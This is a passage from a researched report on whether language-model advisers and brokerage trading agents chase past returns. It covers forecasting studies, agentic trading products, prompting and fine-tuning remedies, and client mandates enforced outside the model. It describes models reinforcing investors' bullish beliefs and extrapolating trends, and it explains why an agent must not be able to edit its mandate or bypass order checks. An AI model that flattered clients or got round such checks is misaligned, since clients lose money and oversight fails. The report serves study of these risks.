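These comparisons concern risk and gender. To compare return chasing, researchers would need to give human advisers and models the same clients and funds, vary only the funds' past returns, and see whose recommendations changed more. The Forcerank players are the best human comparison so far, but they were playing a game and had no clients.

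### Where the tendency may come from

Gao and colleagues suggest two sources of return chasing. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums. Much of that financial writing treats a rising price as a reason to expect further rises. Developers then train the model on examples and on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters expect rising prices to keep rising, they may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

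Both explanations are plausible, but Gao and colleagues didn't test either one. They examined the model only after both stages of training. If raters caused the problem, an earlier version that had learned only from text should extrapolate less. If financial writing caused it, so should a model trained without such writing. Neither test would need data from real clients.

Some results suggest a broader cause than financial writing. Qwen overreacted to sequences of random numbers unrelated to markets. When Chen and colleagues relabeled their stock returns as changes in companies' cash flows, GPT-4o extrapolated them almost as before. Perhaps models that learn by continuing text also tend to continue whatever numbers they have just seen. This guess would explain why the loading hardly changed when the simulated returns stopped trending.

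GPT-4o can explain extrapolation bias when asked about investors' mistakes, and it can summarize the research on short-term reversals. But it doesn't reliably apply this knowledge when it makes a forecast, and instructions to avoid the bias have only partly helped. In a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Clifton Green, one of Chen's co-authors, describes current systems as a mix of models that imitate how people think, which are useful for research, and models that give expert advice. He says the two should be separate.

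### What is known about newer models

The advice studies include models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but the newest models in the forecasting studies are from 2025. So the strongest evidence of extrapolation comes from models that companies have since replaced, and the tests of newer models weren't designed to detect it.

Newer models may do somewhat better. Bini and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that behavior varied across model generations, and that models had human-like distortions in their preferences but were more rational in tasks about beliefs. A newer model might also write a short program to check whether a series trends before forecasting it, which would probably have helped with the simulated returns. But portfolio drift hardly differed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, so a newer version doesn't necessarily behave better than an older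 one.

Repeating the Forcerank test on a current model would be fairly simple, because it needs only tables of past returns and a standard prompt. It would be encouraging if the model's forecasts gave little weight to the latest week's returns, but that wouldn't show how the same model responds to a client who asks for last year's best technology fund.

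## What changes when an AI agent places the trades?

An AI agent can turn a forecast or a client's wish into a trade within seconds, and trade again a minute later. This could increase return chasing, or it could help people keep to a plan they would otherwise abandon. Brokerages have offered these agents only since spring 2026, so most of the evidence comes from experiments rather than customers' accounts.

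### The products

The brokerage Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on May 27, 2026, which lets customers link an outside AI agent to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer adds a link to Claude, ChatGPT or a similar program, signs in on a desktop computer, opens a separate "agentic" account and puts money into it. The agent can read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the agentic account.

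In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) says customers get an alert for every trade, can follow the agent's activity and profits in the app, and can disconnect it with one tap. The agent may show the customer an order first, but it can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. At first, agents could trade only stocks. Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026* (2026) reports that they can now also trade cryptocurrency and simple options, contracts that can quickly lose all their value.

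Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents." If a trade looks wrong, its support staff can check what the customer asked for and what the agent did, but only after the trade.

On September 29, Robinhood announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which needs no outside program. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a demonstration in which the user chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

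| Product | Launched or announced in 2026 | Who supplies the AI | What the customer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Agents | March 31 | Public | The task, before it starts |
| Robinhood, Agentic Trading | May 27 | The customer | Each trade, or none |
| Webull, Agentic Trading | June 11 | The customer | Each trade |
| SoFi, Composer | June 23 | SoFi | The strategy, before it starts |
| Robinhood Agents | September 29 | Robinhood, using other companies' models | Each trade, unless the customer turns this off |

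According to Roberts, Coinbase and eToro also let customers connect their own agents. Roberts includes Public too, but Finder describes it as closed to outside agents.

A firm-deployed agent is one that a broker builds or chooses and offers to its customers. The broker decides which models to offer and what data they receive, and can change the agent for all its customers at once. A customer-connected agent comes from another company, and the customer links it to a brokerage account. The broker controls only that connection, including which account the agent can use and which orders it can send.

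SoFi's Composer is unusual because the AI only helps write a strategy. The trades then follow fixed rules, so no language model makes forecasts while the account is running.

The controls in these products limit how much an agent can lose and let the customer see what it has done, but they don't check why it trades. An agent that puts the whole agentic account into last month's best-performing stock stays within its limits, and a customer who also likes the stock will probably approve the trade.

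### Agreeing with the client

A client who wants last year's best performer may be able to persuade an agent that buying it is a good idea. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested how people use a chatbot when making investment decisions. They gave 374 participants a chatbot, a search engine or no extra information. As LeCompte describes in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, participants first chose between an ordinary ETF, a similar ETF that followed environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the investments' names, and then revisited the choice with any tool they had been assigned.

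The researchers had also led participants to hold particular beliefs. Those with the chatbot could confirm and strengthen these beliefs by asking it to make the case for what they already wanted to believe, even though the chatbot itself wasn't biased. The chatbot also made them more confident in their choices.

*Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared an AI model's replies to posts on Reddit's r/wallstreetbets forum with the replies people had written. It used a language model to estimate the probability that a stock would rise, first from the post alone and then from the post plus a reply. Adding the AI reply raised the estimate by about 3 percentage points on average, while adding the human reply lowered it by about 23.

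The model was more positive than people about stocks that the investor expected to fall, too. If it had just been agreeing with investors, it would have been more negative about those stocks, so Balasubramaniam and colleagues interpret the result as a general bullish bias. A version of the same model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions was less bullish, which suggests that this training made the bias worse.

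The model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is small and old, and people on this forum may be unusually harsh critics of each other's ideas. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot would discourage someone from buying a fund that had just risen. The closest comparison is the study by Mullainathan and colleagues, in which human advisers encouraged return chasing.

An agent can also cause harm without agreeing with the client. Public (2026) says that its Agents trade on users' specific instructions, and FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* stresses that they do only what the customer tells them. This protects customers from bad trades that an agent might otherwise choose on its own. But if a customer asks for an agent that moves their money into the best-performing sector every month, an agent that follows those instructions will chase returns.

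### Trading often

Robinhood's planned Loops feature will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, whereas human advisers have other clients and go home at night. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees testing the agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute, though the terms for customers may differ.

In September, Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times a day per account. The tools also look up prices and balances, so the number of trades is probably much lower, although Roberts describes these uses as transactions. Robinhood's announcement doesn't include how often agents trade.

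Frequent trading is expensive even without commissions, because a trader usually buys at a slightly higher price than they could sell for at that moment. Suppose moving the whole account from one stock to another costs 0.1% of its value. Doing this once a month costs about 1.2% a year, once a week about 5%, and every trading day about 22%. An agent that always held the latest winner could lose most of a normal year's stock returns to these costs, even if its choices were no worse than random.

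The agent's choices may also be worse over short periods, since GPT-4o relied heavily on the latest week's return in the Forcerank test. A weekly Loop would give such a model 52 chances a year to act on its forecasts, compared with one under an annual review.

But an agent can check often without trading often. It could check a portfolio every morning and trade only when the weights had moved too far from their targets. It could also do the opposite of buying recent winners, like the agent in one of Robinhood's examples, which buys a stock whenever it falls by 2% in a day. No published study seems to have compared agents that differ only in how often they can trade, so it isn't known how much frequent trading adds to return chasing.

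### Reacting to its own gains and losses

An agent that manages an account for months can see how its earlier trades turned out. The first tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* included ones that gave the agent the cost of its current holdings and each stock's latest price and previous close. Those tools alone would show the agent what it had gained or lost and how each stock had moved since the previous trading day, but not how the stock had done over ten years.

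Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, studied how models respond to such information in a simulated market. Each market had 20 or 24 AI traders, who began with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period with equal probability, while cash earned 5%. The fair price was therefore

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

where 0.7 is the average dividend. The traders had the information to calculate this price, which stayed the same for all 20 periods.

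The AI traders still extrapolated recent price changes. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who surveys show often fail to act on what they say they expect. Inertia may protect people from some of their bad forecasts, but an agent lacks that protection. When prices rose into a bubble, the traders wrote in their reasoning about chasing momentum and riding the bubble.

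But they also showed a disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. This works against return chasing and is the reverse of what the Canadian advisers and their clients did. So an agent might buy a stock because of its forecasts, then react to its own gain by selling too early.

The experiment doesn't show which tendency would be stronger in a customer's account, or whether an agent takes bigger risks after a run of successful trades, which would be the most worrying reaction. Remembering its successes could make an agent more likely to do this. The agent that Robinhood's employees tested kept a memory based on the account and earlier conversations, which influenced its later actions.

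### Choosing an agent by its results

Customers can chase returns by choosing whichever agent or strategy did best last year, even if they don't buy any recent winners themselves. Pension plans made a similar mistake when hiring fund managers.

SoFi's customers can choose from more than 2,000 strategies built by other users and see how each would have performed in the past. If none of 2,000 strategies reflected any skill, and their annual returns varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best one would typically beat the average by about 34 points through luck alone. Real strategies often hold similar stocks, so the gap would be smaller, but a customer who sorts them by past return will still see a very high return at the top that is largely due to luck.

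The differences between models may be mostly luck too. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports a live record of daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. About a month after each call, 54.0% of Claude's calls, 53.6% of Gemini's and 56.0% of DeepSeek's were profitable. A gap of two points could easily be chance even if every call were an independent test, and these calls were not all independent, because many covered the same stocks over overlapping periods.

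Zhang also devised a policy that combined the models' calls. The money it invested earned 51% a year beyond what its market risk would explain. Most of this came from two chip stocks, Micron and AMD, and Zhang had tested the policy on the same data used to develop its rules. Zhang points out both problems, but a customer comparing agents in an app might see only the 51% figure.

There is no good evidence yet on how customers choose agents, whether they switch after a bad month, or what results they get. In July 2026, The Information judged that agentic trading was too new for the firms involved to tell how well agents were doing.

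### Many accounts, few models

Thousands of human advisers can make the same mistake, but they make it separately and at different times, whereas customers' AI agents may all use a handful of models. Roberts raises the possibility that agents might confer and buy or sell an asset together. They could also do this without communicating if the same news or price chart led them all to the same conclusion.

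Zhang's record gives some idea of how similar the models are. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all said Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets, and 95.6% of the time when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over the previous month or so. The correlation between their errors was 0.96. The number of independent opinions that three such models provide is

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

so asking all three was barely better than asking one. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

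These figures probably overstate how much the models agree. Zhang didn't count a Hold as a call, so the comparison leaves out days when one model chose Hold. Sells also made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls but only 1.8% of Claude's. When three models all choose Buy, they must be right or wrong together, so the high error correlation adds little to the finding that they agreed.

The record also isn't clear evidence of return chasing. If the models had been chasing the market's returns, they should have recommended buying much less often after it fell, but unanimous Buys dropped by only 1.4 percentage points. The models seem to have favored large technology stocks in almost any conditions. Their unanimous Buys were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these stocks rose in general, so the shared opinion had some value, but it also created a shared risk. Nvidia, one of the stocks in the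 record, lost 47% between October 7 and November 20, and customers whose agents had all bought it would have lost money at the same time.

Return chasing would make this kind of agreement more dangerous. If many agents buy a stock because it rose, their orders push the price up further, and the next agent to check sees an even better recent return. In Ouyang and Sui's simulated markets, an excess of buy orders over sell orders predicted later price rises. Evidence from real markets is indirect. Zhang cites a study that found trading in hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as it would if investors were relying on the same models.

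Agentic accounts are probably still too few to move the price of a large stock. Robinhood reported 150,000 of them in September, equal to about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million customers. It would take much less money to start such a spiral in a small company's shares or a little-known cryptocurrency.

### How agents could reduce return chasing

The best evidence on the other side comes from a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment on herding, in which traders ignore what they know and follow the crowd, but replaced the original 32 financial professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

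In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal of its value that is right 70% of the time. Traders can also see earlier trades, which move the price. In the two main versions, the models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models traded regardless of their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

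The models traded independently partly because they failed to learn from other traders. In one session, after a series of sales had driven the price from 50 to 15.52, an agent received a bad signal. It calculated that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, for an expected value of 30, and bought it. But the earlier sales suggested that other traders had also received bad signals, so the true chance was much lower. The models followed the crowd much more often when Hansen and Lee told them when it would be profitable.

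These findings seem to contradict the forecasting studies, in which models relied heavily on recent returns. One likely reason is that the Federal Reserve experiment gave each model a private signal and told it how accurate the signal was, while GPT-4o had only past returns in the Forcerank contests. An agent picking stocks for a client is often in a position closer to GPT-4o's. It can read the news, but it seldom has a signal that it knows is 70% likely to be right.

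Herding, which means following other traders against one's own information, is also different from return chasing, which means following past prices. Hansen and Lee didn't study what happens when many investors use the same model. Even if a model ignores the crowd in a laboratory, all its copies can still make the same trade.

Other experiments also have conflicting results on whether AI traders create bubbles. Hansen and Lee cite a study by Henning and colleagues in which models kept prices close to fair value, in a market similar to the one where Ouyang and Sui found extrapolation. The tendency to extrapolate may therefore depend on the model and the instructions as well as on the market.

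An agent's other advantage is that it doesn't get frightened or tired, or forget to rebalance. A person who plans to keep 60% in stocks may find it hard to buy more after a crash, while an agent can do it as easily as on any other day. Robinhood lists rebalancing as a possible use for its agents. But language models seem to need an explicit instruction to rebalance, since GPT-5.2 mostly let portfolios drift when people asked it for general advice.

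Even general advice from a model may be better than what many people do on their own. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues that included job losses and market slumps, clients who followed the models' advice spent less during their working years and built up savings for hard times, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. In the experiment by Damm and colleagues, people with a chatbot were also more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. As with human advisers, this benefit could outweigh the cost of a little return chasing.

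An agent can keep to a plan only as long as its owner lets it. Robinhood's customers can disconnect an agent with one tap, which they need in case it malfunctions. But after a crash, a frightened customer can also disconnect the agent the day before it is due to buy stocks, and then sell everything.

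## Can prompts or further training remove the tendency?

In the forecasting studies, some prompts reduced extrapolation but none removed it. Further training removed it from one model's stock forecasts, but the model then forecast lower returns for recent winners and became far too optimistic about stocks in general. An agent that follows a client's plan may not need return forecasts, and leaving them out avoids some of these problems.

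### Telling the model to avoid the mistake

Instructions are the easiest remedy to try, because any customer can type one. Chen and colleagues tried adding four instructions to the prompt that gave GPT-4o twelve monthly returns and asked it to forecast the direction of the US stock market. They scored each forecast as 1 for a rise, 0 for no change and −1 for a fall. A loading of 9.17 on the latest month's return therefore means the forecast was about 0.92 higher when that return was 10 percentage points higher.

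| Added instruction | Loading on the latest month | Sum of the loadings on all twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.17 | 40.2 |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 37.2 |
| Consider an appropriate model | 7.61 | 37.6 |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 32.7 |
| Summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's research | 6.21 | 30.7 |

All these weights should have been close to zero, because past returns didn't predict the next six months in these data. Telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases lowered the total weight by 19% but slightly raised the weight on the latest month. Telling it to consider a model mostly moved weight from the latest month to the one before.

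Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, perhaps because the model's reasons also relied on extrapolation. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its forecasts, it mainly pointed to recent gains as a sign of upward momentum.

The research summary worked best. In it, Chen and colleagues told the model that investors tend to expect trends to continue, that these expectations predict returns poorly, and that it should consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse or persist. This cut the loading on the latest month by about a third. In an earlier draft, they reported that a longer summary of the same research cut it by about 40%, to 5.55. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the wording, and the instruction has to name the specific mistake.

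Gao and colleagues found much the same when Qwen3-32B forecast the returns of individual stocks. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor raised its forecasts' loading on last month's return from 0.394 to 0.430. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it cut the loading to 0.234. Even with that paragraph in the prompt, stocks that Qwen forecast to return 10 percentage points more than others returned about 1 point less.

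The same warning helped least on sequences of pure chance, where Qwen overreacted most. The coefficient that measures overreaction is zero for an ideal forecaster and negative for one who overreacts. It moved only from −0.456 to −0.438 on these sequences, compared with −0.260 to −0.150 on sequences where each number carried over fully into the next.

Longer instructions can also make models less rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on sixteen questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor increased rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step procedure for choosing rationally didn't help. Adding a summary of the mistakes people make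 with gambles and an instruction to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29%.

Bini and colleagues suspect that too much information makes a prompt less effective. They also found that three large models made more biased forecasts of a random series when the prompt described the process behind it in detail. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the longer summary worked better in the stock market test. A firm can't assume that adding a research summary to its agent's prompt will help, even if the summary is accurate.

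### The prompt that seemed to work

Winder and colleagues had much more success when they told ChatGPT to avoid common investment mistakes, such as active management and a lack of diversification. The share of the portfolio in the three most heavily traded stocks, their measure of trend chasing, fell until it no longer differed significantly from the index fund's 9%. Telling ChatGPT that the investor didn't want to pay management fees didn't change this share.

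Both results can be explained without any change in what the model expected of the market. Individual shares carry no management fee, so a portfolio of famous companies meets the request to avoid fees. The broader instruction is close to a request for index funds, and a portfolio of index funds will hold roughly the benchmark's share of popular stocks. In a further test, the investor asked for socially responsible investments. Trend chasing fell again, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned diversification. However, the portfolio became more actively managed and held too much in utilities.

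The tasks also differed: Chen and colleagues supplied almost nothing but past returns and asked for a forecast, whereas Winder and colleagues supplied no returns and asked for a portfolio. An instruction can change which products a model recommends without changing its forecasts. This may be enough for a client who just wants a diversified portfolio. But if the client then asks which of three technology funds to buy, and the agent looks up their returns, the instruction to diversify gives little guidance and the agent's forecasts again affect what it recommends.

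### Changing the model itself

Gao and colleagues went further and fine-tuned Qwen, which means training a finished model on examples of the answers they wanted. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They recorded the original model's forecasts on a set of test prompts, which they kept out of the training.
2. They wrote new prompts of the same kind and paired each with a better answer. For the random series, this was the best possible forecast given the formula. Nobody knows the best forecast for a stock, so they used the return it actually earned in the next month.
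3. They trained the model on these pairs, checked it regularly on separate validation data, and stopped when its forecasts there no longer improved.
4. They gave the trained model the original test prompts and compared the results.

Stock returns from 2001 to 2011 were used for training, those from 2012 to 2015 for validation, and those from 2016 to 2024 for testing. Any single month's return is mostly chance, but over thousands of examples the model can learn what tends to follow a given history. The training set for the random series had about 30,000 examples.

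Changing all of Qwen's 32 billion parameters would have been expensive and could have damaged its other abilities. Gao and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Parts of the model multiply an input x by a large grid of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

Training changes only B and A. Because B starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as before. For example, if W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns and the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, training adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The training cost a few hundred dollars in total.

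| Measure on the test data | Before training | After training | Ideal or actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction coefficient, pure chance | −0.456 | −0.073 (not significant) | 0 |
| Standard deviation of forecasts for the next value, pure chance | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Loading on last month's stock return | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Extra return on stocks forecast to earn 10 points more | −0.7 points | 1.4 points | 10 points |
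| Average forecast of a stock's monthly return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The improvement on the random series is real, but the overreaction coefficient exaggerates it. The coefficient relates forecast errors to revisions. On the random series, the trained model's early forecasts still had a standard deviation of 12.1, and that noise makes the revisions larger without making the errors more predictable, which pushes the coefficient toward zero. The smaller spread of the next-value forecasts is better evidence that the training worked.

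### A bet in the other direction

With stocks, the training overcorrected. When last month's return was 10 points higher, the trained model's forecast for the next month was 1.2 points lower, while the actual return was only about half a point lower. Its forecasts were at least in the right direction, but they explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns that remained after adjusting for differences between companies and months.

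The trained model was also much too optimistic. Its average forecast of 2.9% a month compounds to about 41% a year, compared with about 14% for the actual average. The original model's average forecast had been about right. The loadings measure only how forecasts vary with past returns, so they can't show whether forecasts are too high overall. An agent that relied on these forecasts to divide a client's money between stocks and bonds would put far too much in stocks.

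Even with the right average, the model would still favor last month's losers over last month's winners, and an agent that followed it would have to keep trading as the rankings changed. That could be as far from what the client asked for as return chasing is. A cautious client who wants 60% in a broad stock fund has no use for monthly bets on reversals or trends.

The right correction also depends on the horizon, since stocks have tended to reverse over some horizons and show momentum over others. The trained model's loadings on past returns were negative or close to zero for every month that Gao and colleagues report, so it had not learned momentum. If they had trained it on six-month returns from 1965 to 1989, a period in which Jegadeesh and Titman found strong momentum, it would probably have learned to favor winners. Training on actual returns teaches a model the patterns of one period,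 which may have disappeared by the time an agent trades on them.

The random series don't have this weakness, because the formula determines the correct forecast. A developer could train a model on many such series to teach it when a pattern justifies extrapolation and when it doesn't. It is unknown whether that training would carry over to real stocks. Gao and colleagues trained separately for each task, using training prompts in the same form as the test prompts. They didn't test whether the correction holds when the prompt includes a chart, an enthusiastic news story, or a message from a client who wants last year's best fund. They also tested forecasts, not portfolios, so there is no evidence yet that clients would earn more with the trained model.

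Most customers couldn't use this remedy, because someone who connects ChatGPT or Claude to a brokerage account can't change the model's weights. The model's developer could, and so could a broker that builds its agent on a downloadable model such as Qwen. Either would need to repeat the tests whenever it replaced the model.

### Doing without forecasts

An agent that keeps to a plan can do much of its work without forecasting returns. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and wants to keep that 60/40 split. Stocks rise 20% and bonds stay flat, so the account is now worth $112,000, with $72,000 in stocks. To rebalance, the agent calculates 60% of $112,000, which is $67,200, and sells $4,800 of stocks. It needs only the current value of each holding and the target weights. Ordinary software can do the calculation, while the language model explains the trade or asks whether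 the client's plans have changed.

Someone still has to choose the target weights, which requires an assumption about long-run returns. But a firm can make that assumption once, from long return histories, and use it for every client until there is a documented reason to change it, so that the language model cannot revise it after a good month.

Forecasts would be harder to avoid for a client who wants help picking individual stocks, and there is demand for such help. According to a Princeton (2026) summary of a talk by Clifton Green, 57% of investors use AI to research stocks, and about a third of those investors use it to make final decisions to buy or sell. For such a client, an agent could still follow a tested momentum rule without making forecasts itself, by having ordinary software rank the stocks.

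### Hiding recent returns

Another option is to let the model give advice without showing it recent returns. No published study seems to have tested this directly by giving the same agent the same clients and funds, with and without return histories. Indirect evidence suggests that partial measures don't achieve much.

Relabeling the returns as cash flows made little difference to GPT-4o's forecasts. When Chen and colleagues supplied 24 weeks of returns instead of 12, their overall measure of extrapolation fell only from 38.0 to 33.2. The human players' figure was 12.2.

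Showing price charts instead of numbers had a larger effect. The loading on the latest week fell from 38.84 to 6.29, but the loadings on the few weeks before it rose, and the total for all twelve weeks fell by only about 40%. Past returns explained 2.4% of the variation in the chart-based rankings, compared with 35.3% when the model had the numbers. Chen and colleagues note that weekly returns are hard to read from daily charts, so the model may have been ranking the stocks partly at random, which would also lower the loadings.

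A single ten-year average might work better than a list of returns, because it gives last year no more weight than any other year. But it would still include a lucky year, as the ten-year figures in fund advertisements do.

Removing all returns from an agent's data doesn't erase what the model learned in training. The chatbots that Winder and colleagues tested favored popular shares without seeing any return data, although GPT-5.2's preference for diversified funds is more encouraging. An agent with web access can also look up any returns the broker leaves out.

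Withholding returns can also keep an agent from recognizing that a client is chasing them, as when the client asks to move everything into a fund that gained 40% last year. A firm could give the model past returns when it talks to the client, but calculate orders from the target weights alone. The model could then explain why last year's gain is a poor reason to buy, and a bad forecast couldn't change the size of an order unless the client agreed to change the plan.

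## Which account limits would keep an agent to the client's plan?

Calculating orders from target weights keeps a bad forecast from affecting an account only if the agent cannot trade any other way. In a safer design, the language model talks with the client, explains trades and proposes changes to the plan. Ordinary software uses a fixed rule to work out the orders from the client's mandate. The broker's system then checks every order against the same mandate and refuses any that break it.

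The model must not be able to edit the mandate, and it must not hold login details that let it bypass the check on its orders. When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker can't control the model but can still store the mandate and refuse orders that violate it. Brokerages' existing controls, such as a separate account with a trading limit, cap the loss but don't check trades against a plan.

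*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests AI portfolio managers on S&P 500 stocks with a similar design. Its software turns a written mandate into numerical limits. "Conservative" means at most 5% in any one company, at most 30 companies, and 10% in cash, while "aggressive" allows 25% in one company. A language model proposes portfolio weights, and a fixed program trims them to fit the limits.

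If the client's instructions are unclear or contradictory, OpenPM uses its "balanced" limits, which allow 10% in one company. A cautious client who gave unclear instructions would therefore get looser limits than they wanted. A broker should ask the client again and apply the strictest limits in the meantime.

### What the mandate contains

Without a written plan, the client's level of risk depends partly on which model they use. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Gemini's default answers were moderately risky and consistent, Llama's leaned toward lower risk, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. A broker that left the level of risk to the model could change it for every client by switching model suppliers.

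A mandate for a client with $100,000 might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Example | Return chasing it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights | 60% stocks, 40% bonds | Holding more stocks because they rose |
| Bands | 5 percentage points either side | Letting past winners take over the portfolio |
| Permitted products | Broad index funds and shares of large companies | Buying last year's best sector fund |
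| Ceiling on holdings | Outside index funds, 5% in any one company and 10% in any one industry | Putting everything into one popular stock |
| Turnover cap | Purchases worth 25% of the account a year, not counting deposits and rebalancing | Switching to the latest winner every month |
| Waiting period | 30 days for changes to the mandate after stocks move 15% within six months | Rewriting the plan during a rally or a crash |

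The numbers are only illustrative. The right ones depend on the client.

The rule trades only when stocks move outside a band of 55% to 65% of the account, and it then brings them back to 60%. The model shouldn't be free to choose a weight within the band, because it could then chase returns without breaking a limit by holding 65% after good months and 55% after bad ones.

The order check also has to depend on which way a trade moves the portfolio. Suppose a long rally takes stocks to 75% of the account and the rule sells in two steps, first down to 67%. A system that accepts only orders that leave the portfolio inside the band would reject the first step and leave the client with 75% in stocks. The check should also accept orders that bring the weights closer to their targets.

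A limit on each holding doesn't protect a client from several holdings that fall together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to bet on real events, mostly the weather, and limited each model to 15% of its account in any one market. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in about five hours, when several related bets failed together. Three chip stocks at 5% each could also fall together while satisfying a limit on single companies, so the example mandate also limits the share held in any one industry.

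Zhang and colleagues applied the 15% limit to what a model had paid for a position. For a client's portfolio, the limit should apply to the position's current value, because otherwise a stock that kept rising could grow to take up most of the account without any new orders.

The turnover cap limits trading costs as well as return chasing. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, five models each managed a simulated $1 million for 44 trading days and could trade daily. Two of them bought and sold more than 40 times the account's value. They beat an S&P 500 fund before costs, earning 7.4% and 6.8% against its 5.8%, but trailed it after costs, with 4.8% and 5.1%.

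### Rebalancing and chasing compared

The client starts with $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. Stocks rise 30% and bonds stay flat, so the account holds $118,000, of which $78,000, or 66%, is in stocks. That is outside the band, so the rule sells $7,200 of stocks to get back to 60%. An agent that took the rally as a reason to hold 80% in stocks would buy $16,400 more instead. The table shows what happens next if bonds stay flat again:

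| Account after the 30% rise | Value if stocks then fall 20% | Value if stocks then rise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced to 60% stocks | $103,840 | $132,160 |
| Left alone at 66% | $102,400 | $133,600 |
| Raised to 80% | $99,120 | $136,880 |

The chasing account ends $4,720 behind the rebalanced one if stocks fall and $4,720 ahead if they rise, so you can't tell from a single outcome which decision was better. If a fall and a rise are equally likely, all three accounts are worth $118,000 on average, but the gap between the good and bad outcomes is $37,760 for the chasing account and $28,320 for the rebalanced one. Since stocks have usually returned more than bonds over long periods, the chasing account would probably earn more on average, but only by taking a risk that the client had decided not to take.

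The turnover cap wouldn't stop the $16,400 purchase, which is only 14% of the account. The target weights would block it, because the purchase moves the account further from its 60% target. If the client then asked to raise the target to 80%, the waiting period would apply, because stocks have just risen 30%.

### What robo-advice shows

Robo-advisers, services that choose or manage portfolios by formula, offer some evidence on how well fixed rules work. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The tool calculated the mix of stocks with the best expected return for its risk, and placed the trades needed when the client clicked a button.

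The tool helped clients who had owned only one or two stocks. On average, they roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile. Clients who had already owned more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their average performance didn't improve.

To measure trend chasing, D'Acunto and colleagues counted how many of the five trading days before a purchase had been good days for the stock. Before clients used the tool, the average was 2.45, or about half the days, so they weren't chasing trends on average. Afterward, it fell by only 0.03 days, or 1.2%, while their tendency to sell winners and keep losers fell by about 30%. A five-day measure would also miss a client who buys last year's best stock after a quiet week.

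Trend chasing also fell relative to clients who had missed a phone call promoting the tool. But the clients in the other group had all answered the call and agreed to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

This is weak evidence that rule-based advice prevents return chasing. The typical client used the tool once and could trade freely before and after, so it didn't hold anyone to a plan. Its formula also used the previous three years of data, and D'Acunto and colleagues thought it would probably put too much into stocks that had risen strongly. A fixed rule can therefore chase returns if its inputs include recent returns, but not if it uses only target weights and current values.

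A newer comparison also favors rules over a model's judgment. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a simple trend-following rule made more money than every AI agent tested, and no agent had a significant return beyond what its market exposure would explain. The test used some of today's largest companies, which probably inflated the returns of a rule that buys rising stocks. The paper advises builders not to let the model time the market. They should decide in advance how much it must keep in cash and how much it may invest, and build those limits into both its instructions and the account.

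### Why the limits belong outside the model

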